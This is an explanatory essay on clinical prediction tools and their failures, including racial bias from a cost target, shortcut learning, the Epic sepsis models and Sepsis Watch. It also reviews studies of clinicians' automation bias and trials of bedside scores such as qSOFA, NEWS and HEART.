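Leaving race out of a model does not prevent this kind of harm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that American health systems used to offer extra help to patients with complex needs. The model did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But health systems spent about $1,800 less a year per Black patient than per equally ill white patient, partly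 because Black patients had poorer access to care.

The model predicted cost well for both Black and white patients, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the health of patients with the same score. Among patients who scored just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

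This fault had little to do with the model's complexity, since a five-item points score fitted to cost would have had it too. Whoever chose the target was best placed to prevent it, followed by a purchaser who asked exactly what the score predicted.

Shortcuts are harder to foresee. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from two American institutions. At one, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and at the other about 1%. A network could identify which institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, using features such as the markers that technicians place on the image. Because the pneumonia rates differed so much, ranking every X-ray from the first institution above every X-ray from the second, with no information about the lungs, gave an AUROC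 of 0.86.

The pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.82 on X-rays from a third. The shortcut may not have caused the whole drop, since patients and equipment also differed. Radiologists at the first two institutions could not have found the problem by watching the network work. They would have needed data from another institution or a deliberate test of whether the network could identify the hospital.

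### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented failure of a learned model in hospitals involved both a poor target and inputs that revealed the answer. Epic Systems, the records company behind the Epic Deterioration Index, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which people can often read, but Epic kept it proprietary. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

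*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

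Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold without the tuning a hospital should do first, and that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms. It also said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that the 183 patients showed its value.

The point about thresholds is true, but it cannot explain the model's AUROC of 0.63, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would have missed more than two-thirds of the cases, and Epic itself recommended a range of 5 to 8.

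University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently from his team's. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and timed its onset by when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis.

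Its inputs made this worse, because they included antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and counted predictions up to three different moments. The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test:

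| Predictions counted | AUROC | Septic stays flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Some of the fall from 0.87 is expected, because less is known about a patient early in a stay. But in 85% of septic stays, doctors had placed one of those orders before the patient met the criteria, so most of the model's apparent skill came too late to help. A manager who tested the model on complete stays would have seen 0.87 and been satisfied. A doctor at the bedside might have noticed that alerts kept arriving for patients already on antibiotics, but would have had no way to measure this.

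The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied by hospital. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to pick out among very sick patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) is among the other studies that reported poor results for the model.

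### What is known about its successor

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from boosted trees, which a hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had done this tuning:

| Health system | AUROC | Score at which it caught 60% of cases | Positive predictive value | Septic encounters left out of the test |
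|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and the successor's was higher at every site. Epic also seems to have largely fixed the original's worst fault. The successor's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

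The same score means different things in different places, though. A threshold of 37, which suited Emory, would have caught far fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without one (see the last column of the table). If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases, not 60%. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that a warning would have added nothing.

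The way researchers count alerts also makes a large difference to measured accuracy. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the model at three hospitals around Boston without showing its scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score from each stay, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for too many alarms, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Under this rule, an early false alert could block a later true one.

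A sepsis model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. For the same scores and patients, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and these patients are easy to rank below septic ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC of 0.89 fell to 0.75.

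None of the three definitions fully meets a doctor's needs. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* asked 153 clinicians when they would have started antibiotics in eight real cases. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset under Sepsis-3, the definition that Epic used to train the successor. A model that perfectly predicted this onset two hours ahead would still alert doctors five hours after the average time the clinicians chose.

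### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University's Sepsis Watch did much better when tested at other hospitals. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's readings in sequence, and nobody can read it as they could a regression. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. Duke had trained the network on its own patients from 2014 and 2015, so it stayed accurate despite the passage of several years, a change of state and a pandemic.

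Epic's 0.63 and Duke's 0.96 are not a fair comparison of the two models. Several of the researchers who tested Duke's model work at Duke, and the test covered only the first 36 hours of emergency visits, where sepsis is easier to spot than on a ward. A case counted as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a blood culture, and the model's inputs included drugs the patient had been given. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports no test restricted to the time before doctors suspected sepsis, the kind of test that revealed the weakness of Epic's original model.

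The positive predictive values are closer than one would expect from the AUROCs. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 16% and 24% of Sepsis Watch's alerts were correct, compared with 13% to 26% for Epic's successor at its four sites. This comparison is also rough, because definitions and sepsis rates differ. Still, the Ohio result is good evidence that an unreadable model can work at a new site. Epic's original model shows that a regression can fail badly, in that case more because of secrecy and a poor prediction target than because of complexity.

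### Changes that nobody announces

A model can also get worse after passing its tests. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news site STAT, which found that the predictive value of Epic's original model had dropped significantly over time.

Learned models take their inputs from hospital databases, which change for reasons unrelated to the models. A laboratory may rename a test, or a country may replace its diagnosis codes, as the United States did in October 2015. A model may go on producing plausible scores with an input missing. In the Massachusetts study, the software treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as room air, which is sensible when nurses leave the box empty for patients who need no oxygen. But if the data feed broke, the software would treat every patient on oxygen as breathing room air, whereas a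 nurse filling in a NEWS2 chart by hand would still see the oxygen mask.

Retraining can introduce new errors. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* notes that Sepsis Watch may prompt treatment for patients who then never develop sepsis. A new version trained on those records could wrongly learn that such patients were at low risk even without treatment.

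### Scattered slips and repeated faults

The table below compares these failures. The first five rows come from scoring rules and published equations, and the last four from learned models.

| Failure | How it shows | Who can see it | Test that finds it | How fast it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or charting slip | Total doesn't match the readings | A colleague at the bedside | Recalculate from the chart | One set of readings at a time |
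| Disagreement over an item | Two doctors reach different totals | A supervisor with both scores | Two people score the same patients | One scorer at a time |
| Use on unsuitable patients | Too many or too few events | A hospital with outcome records | Local validation | With each new place of use |
| Drift | Predicted risks move away from event rates | A guideline body or large health system | Calibration by year and by treatment | Over years, to all users |
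| Unjustified term, such as race | Same readings, different result | Anyone who reads the formula | Reading, then checking results by group | With each laboratory that adopts it |
| Shortcut | Accuracy falls at a new hospital | Researchers with data from several hospitals | Test on a hospital left out of training | With each installation |
| Badly chosen target | Equal scores, unequal illness | An analyst with health records | Compare scores with the outcome that matters | To all users at once |
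| Inputs that echo doctors' suspicions | Alerts follow treatment | A data team with time-stamped orders | Count only predictions made before the first order | To all users at once |
| Change in software or data | Sudden shift in scores or alerts | Hospital data staff | Rerun fixed cases and track missing inputs | Overnight, to every patient affected |

Nurses can catch some small, independent mistakes because they keep taking readings. On the surgical ward, nurses missed a third of the alerts that were due. If those misses were independent, nurses would miss all three alerts for only one in 27 patients who stayed ill through three rounds of readings. The real figure is probably higher, because the same nurse may take consecutive readings and a reassuring total can influence the next one.

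Repeating a calculation does not help in the same way when the fault is in the formula. Epic's original model rescored each Michigan patient every 15 minutes, but in two-thirds of the septic stays the score never reached the alert threshold, because similar inputs to the same calculation produced the same mistake. The kidney equations also repeated their error in every laboratory that used them, so the problem is not limited to learned models.

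A ward can never eliminate slips entirely, however many it catches. A repeated fault, by contrast, leaves a consistent pattern that supervisors can detect with a large enough test, and a single correction, once somebody installs it, can remove the fault everywhere. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using Epic's second sepsis model, but more than 100 were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

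## Whether clinicians catch a tool's mistakes

Much of the case for readable tools depends on the assumption that people who can follow a tool's reasoning will notice its mistakes. The race term in the kidney equations gives some reason to doubt this, since it lasted 22 years even though any doctor could read it. Experiments test the assumption more directly, because researchers can plant a mistake and see how far people correct it.

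### The same model, clear or opaque

The best-controlled experiments on this assumption are about apartment prices. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four of them, with 3,800 Americans recruited online and hypotheses registered in advance.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated what apartments in New York had sold for. Four groups had help from a linear regression, which used either two facts (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people could see the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its output. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose ten ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same price, so any difference in behaviour between the four groups came from how the model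 was presented.

For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price. The average errors on the ordinary apartments were:

| Model shown | Error in guessing its output | Gap between own price and its output | Error in own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two facts | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight facts | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
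| Opaque, two facts | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Opaque, eight facts | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| None | – | – | $331,000 |

People were best at predicting the output of the clear two-fact model and worst at predicting that of the clear eight-fact model, so showing a model's workings helped only when there was little to read. People did not follow the clear two-fact model more closely than the opaque eight-fact one. They would have made smaller errors if they had copied the model.

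The model overpriced the last two apartments, which had unusual layouts. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the screen showed that the model added $350,000 per bathroom. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients made larger errors on it than people who couldn't, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

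A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its advice:

Weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

A value of 1 means the person adopted the model's price, and 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-fact model as to the opaque eight-fact model. This time, people with a clear model corrected the prices of the overpriced apartments as well as everyone else did.

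Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layouts, and that people had looked more carefully when they priced the apartments first. They tested this on another 800 people by telling some of them when an apartment was unusual. Without a warning, the average price for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million with the clear model and $1.32 million with the opaque one. With the warning, both averages fell to $1.27 million.

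The participants were lay people who earned at most $2.50. Doctors know far more about patients than the participants knew about property, and they have more at stake, so the effect may differ in size on a ward. But doctors are also busier, and a NEWS2 chart has seven entries, which is closer to the eight facts in the larger model than to the two in the smaller one.

The experiments also contain some evidence for readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted to invent apartments that the model would overprice, so they read its coefficients and saw that it valued extra bathrooms too highly. They had time and were looking for a fault. Caruana's team found the asthma pattern the same way, by studying a model rather than treating patients with it. Readability seems to help people who audit a model much more than people who use it to decide a case.

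### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from a sound model for three cases and from a systematically biased one for three more. About half also saw image-based explanations.

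The sound model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The smaller drop with explanations could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations might have removed more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse.

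University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' average accuracy fell sharply with biased predictions, even though the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed that the model used bone density to answer a question about the lungs could have ignored the prediction.

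An average can hide this harm. Suppose that a model is biased for one patient in ten and sound for the rest. On the figures without explanations, the clinicians' overall accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points:

(0.9 × 2.9) − (0.1 × 11.3) ≈ 1.5

A hospital that looked only at the overall result would approve the model, even though accuracy fell by 11 points for the affected tenth of its patients.

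Explaining an imaging model's predictions adds little to clinicians' accuracy, even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The surgeons always worked in that order, so some of the first gain may come from having a second look.

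These studies tested explanations added to a model afterwards, which Rudin also distrusts, rather than models that are readable from the start. They weaken the case for adding heatmaps to a black box, but they don't show how well doctors catch a mistake in a points score.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine does not flag. In one of several experiments Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

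Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The drop is probably larger than it would be in practice, because the tool's 30% error rate was far above that of real systems, no patient depended on the answers, and the comparison was with correct advice instead of no advice.

A missing alert can mislead people too. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors. The same could plausibly happen with a paper chart, where a low NEWS2 total might reassure a nurse who would otherwise have worried.

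Language models write fluently, which may make their wrong answers more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

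Doctors offered sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among those who read the flawed advice.

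The course evidently did not protect these doctors fully. But the trial had no untrained group and no group without AI, so it can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none. In a simulation cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI advice than they had been without AI advice. The review also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, which gives some support to tools that a clinician can check quickly.

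Seniority may matter more than a short course. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast imaging decisions with 20 trainee radiologists and found that a higher level of training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09). Because the sample was so small, the true effect could be much weaker.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. A hospital that replaces a learned model with a senior colleague's opinion or a simple scoring rule therefore shouldn't assume that staff will question the new advice more.

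Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that checked whether doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments in their own notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error, because accepting one bad suggestion in fifty would barely change the averages.

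### Skill after months of assistance

Clinicians must be able to do a task themselves to catch a tool's mistakes, and they may lose that ability if they rely on the tool. The evidence for this loss comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

Sánchez summarises a study of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop is worrying, but a simple comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes, such as a change in which patients had colonoscopies without AI.

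Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table gives the share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
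| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' gain while they had the AI was statistically significant. Some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase, one only 14, so the study could have missed a modest change in that group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), before adjusting for differences between patients. This interval just excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, where the counts give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.73, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

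Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Perhaps people's vigilance drops while they are used to a prompt and recovers when they know it won't come back. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors, who got no measurable benefit from the AI, never relied on it enough to lose anything.

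If the first explanation is right, the risk arises when the software fails on a ward that normally depends on it. This also applies to scoring rules if software normally adds up the points.

### The broken leg

Clinicians may also reject a tool's advice when it is right. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little, but they may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

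Paul Meehl's best-known example shows when rejecting a formula is justified. Suppose a formula predicts very well whether a person will go to the cinema this week. If the person has just broken a leg and is in a full-length cast, we should ignore the formula. The injury is too rare for the formula to have included it, nobody disputes it, and its effect is strong enough to settle the question.

Most reasons for overriding a score are weaker than a broken leg. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians who are free to override a formula do worse overall, and wrote that they "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries).

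Some arithmetic shows why this is easy to do. Suppose a rule gives the right yes-or-no answer for 800 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor overrides it for 100 of them:

- If the rule was wrong for 60 of the 100, the doctor fixes 60 errors and creates 40, so the number of correct answers rises to 820.
- If the rule was wrong for 30 of the 100, the doctor fixes 30 errors and creates 70, so it falls to 760.

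In the second case, the doctor picks out patients for whom the rule is wrong 30% of the time, compared with its usual 20%. The doctor can partly spot the rule's mistakes, but overriding it for these patients still causes more errors than it corrects, because the rule is right for 70% of them. Overrides help only if the rule is wrong more than half the time in the cases the doctor chooses.

That threshold assumes both kinds of error are equally bad. If a ward would accept 19 false alarms to find one deteriorating patient, calling for help despite a low score is worthwhile even if the nurse is right only one time in 20. Ignoring a high score is worthwhile only if fewer than one such patient in 20 would deteriorate. The NEWS2 rules reflect this imbalance by making it easier to escalate despite a low score than to disregard a high one.

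Few studies follow up each override of a bedside score. The closest evidence concerns the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which emergency doctors use to decide whether a patient with bleeding in the gut needs a hospital bed. The score uses nine facts about the patient, and American and international guidelines prefer it for bleeding in the upper gut (*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2024). *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) compares the score with doctors' decisions to admit patients or send them home, and finds strong evidence that the doctors used relevant information that the score lacks. The score was still about as accurate as the doctors' decisions, and arguably more accurate.

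Both findings can be true if doctors notice useful extra facts but combine them with the rest less consistently than the score does. That fits Dawes's view of what experts are good at. It suggests that a hospital should identify the extra facts doctors use and try adding them to the score, rather than let doctors overrule it freely.

Studies of vital signs also suggest that judgement and scores miss different patients. *Use of prehospital early warning scores to predict short‐term mortality* reviews an ambulance study in which clinical judgement alone identified 62% of critically ill patients, with a specificity of 94%. Adding the Modified Early Warning Score identified more of these patients but raised more false alarms. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* cites a Danish study, from before hospitals there adopted NEWS, in which one in five patients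 on general wards developed abnormal vital signs and nurses were unaware of half of these cases. Because the nurses did not know about the abnormal signs, rather than deciding not to act on them, the first benefit of a score may be that it makes somebody take the readings and look at them.

A hospital could check whether its clinicians' overrides help. Clinicians using NEWS2 are already asked to record their reasons for not acting on a score, so an auditor could sort these notes by reason and count how many patients in each group deteriorated. If "patient looks well" turns out to be a poor reason and "known long-standing low blood pressure" a good one, the hospital can tell its staff. Overrides of a learned model need the same record, plus the software version that produced the score.

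### One patient at a time, and thousands together

The experiments mix two kinds of mistake. A clinician can detect the first kind from a single patient, for example when a reading is wrong or the tool doesn't account for a broken leg. The second kind appears only as a pattern across many patients, so someone else has to look for it, because examining each patient more closely won't reveal it.

| Fault | Scoring rule | Readable model fitted by computer | Black-box model |
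|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Visible on the chart beside its points | Visible, though recalculating may need a computer | Visible only if the software displays its inputs |
| Missing fact | The list shows what is left out | The list or graphs show what is left out | Hard to tell whether the model has already counted it |
| Unsuitable patient | Clinician compares the patient with the published criteria | The same | The same, if the supplier publishes them |
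| Bad calibration | Only pooled outcomes show it | Only pooled outcomes show it | Only pooled outcomes show it |
| Error in one group | A reader may suspect an item, and pooled outcomes test it | A reader may suspect an item or curve, and pooled outcomes test it | Pooled outcomes show it, if someone checks that group |

Short scoring rules have their clearest advantage in the first two rows, which cover cases like the slipped oxygen probe and the stopped seizure drug described earlier. In these cases, they give clinicians a chance to catch the error. But the apartment experiments suggest that people can overlook a problem even when it is in plain view, so clinicians may still miss it.

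Software running either kind of model can compare each new patient with those in the training data and warn the clinician when the combination of findings is unusual, as the message about odd apartments did. A ward can also ask clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the score. This suits a one-off decision, such as whether to admit someone with chest pain, but would be impractical for a score that updates every 15 minutes.

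Calibration errors are equally hard to catch from the bedside in all three kinds of tool. Errors in particular groups are a partial exception, because auditors can use a readable tool to see where to look. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded facts. When people examined how it worked, they found that a visit from a priest was a strong sign of imminent death. The prediction might be accurate while priests visit mainly the dying, but it would go wrong in a hospital where they visit everyone. A doctor who saw only the final risk would have had no reason to check whether it depended on a priest's visit.

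Comparing a model's results across many cases can also reveal such an error. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians saw only a few of the biased model's predictions, and each one could look like an ordinary mistake. With a few hundred cases, an analyst could compare error rates for patients above and below age 80 without inspecting the model, but only if someone thought to check age.

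## Whether patients do better when either is used

A warning helps a patient only if somebody who can act receives it, believes it, arrives in time and has a treatment that works. Suppose 100 ward patients would die without extra care. A tool flags 80 of them, 90% of those alarms reach someone able to help, staff act promptly on 70% of the alarms that get through, and treatment then saves one patient in five:

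100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 10 lives

A better tool that flagged 90 of the patients would save 11. Keeping the old tool but getting staff to act on 90% of its alarms would save 13. Accuracy also affects the later steps, because staff more readily trust a tool that raises fewer false alarms. But researchers can't work out the benefit from an AUROC, so they have to compare how patients fare with and without the tool.

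### A three-item sepsis score on Saudi wards

Arabi and colleagues tested qSOFA in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021 in SCREEN, one of the largest randomised trials of a scoring rule (appraised in detail by Critical Care Reviews). qSOFA gives one point each for fast breathing (22 or more breaths a minute), low systolic blood pressure (100 or less) and an altered mental state. Software looked for patients who scored at least two points within 12 hours. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software alerted the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge the alert. The hospitals also trained ward staff in how to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

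SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward starts without the alert and gets it at a randomly assigned time. Groups of five wards switched it on one after another, usually two months apart. Before a ward switched on the alert, the software ran there silently, so the researchers knew which patients it would have flagged.

Of 29,442 patients on wards with the alert, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 on wards where it was silent. But after adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% interval 7% to 23%).

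Both results can be right, because patients with the alert mostly came later in the trial. Suppose that without alerts, 2.8% of patients would die early in the trial and 3.6% later on, and that alerts cut both figures by 15%, to 2.4% and 3.1%. If four-fifths of the patients without alerts came early and four-fifths of those with alerts came late, the overall death rates would be 3.0% without alerts and 2.9% with them. Something like this probably happened in Saudi Arabia, where 11.8% of patients on alert wards had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% on silent wards. But few wards were still silent in the last months, so there is little direct evidence of how patients would have done without alerts then.

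The alert changed care, though less than one might expect. Among patients who met the alert criteria, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours on alert wards and 6.8% on silent wards. For a lactate test, the figures were 14.2% and 10.3%. After adjustment, fewer patients on alert wards needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. But more of them started dialysis or similar treatment, more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics make more likely, and more had an emergency call of the kind used for cardiac arrests (1.0% against 0.6%). The increase in emergency calls is hard to reconcile with a fall in deaths. SCREEN is reasonable evidence that a very simple score can save lives when staff have instructions to act on it, but a hospital that copies it should watch for these harms.

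### What NEWS and a chest pain rule have achieved

There are more studies of NEWS, but most are weaker. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) looked for every study that compared patients' outcomes with and without the score, and found 20 (*Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*). Across the 11 studies they pooled, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with NEWS or NEWS2 (95% interval 6% to 34%). They have low certainty in this result because 17 of the 20 studies only compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score.

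The one randomised trial, with 69,656 patients in Belgium, combined NEWS with four hours of training for nurses and a standard way of reporting concerns, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the score. Only two studies covered NEWS2, one in Bangladesh and one with 388 patients in Korea. That is very little direct evidence on outcomes for a score that England's whole hospital system uses, although no study in the review found that either version did harm.

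A scoring rule can also help by showing who needs less care. In 2015, Simon Mahler and his colleagues reported a randomised trial of 282 patients with chest pain. For half of them, doctors used the HEART pathway, which combines the HEART score with two troponin tests three hours apart. Within 30 days, 57% of these patients had a stress test or an angiogram, compared with 69% of those who received usual care. Doctors sent 40% of the pathway group home early, compared with 18% of the usual-care group. None of the patients whom the pathway identified for early discharge died, had a heart attack or needed a blocked artery reopened within 30 days.

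Here the score informed a decision that doctors were already making, and it gave them a reason to do less. No safety events occurred among roughly 60 patients, but with so few patients the true rate could still be about 5%.

Faster testing doesn't always shorten emergency department stays, however. PRESC1SE-MI, a trial covering 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals in 11 countries, compared two troponin tests one hour apart with two tests three hours apart. The laboratory magazine CLP reports that the faster pathway was as safe, with deaths or new heart attacks in 1.1% of patients, compared with 1.2% on the slower one. But patients didn't spend less time in the emergency department, and doctors didn't send more of them straight home.

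### An accurate score that changed one plan in 644

MARS-ED, a Dutch trial, is the clearest example of a learned model that predicted well and changed almost nothing. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), it tested RISKINDEX, which uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate a patient's chance of dying within 31 days. The trial randomly assigned 1,303 emergency patients in Maastricht to ordinary care or to care by doctors who could see the score.

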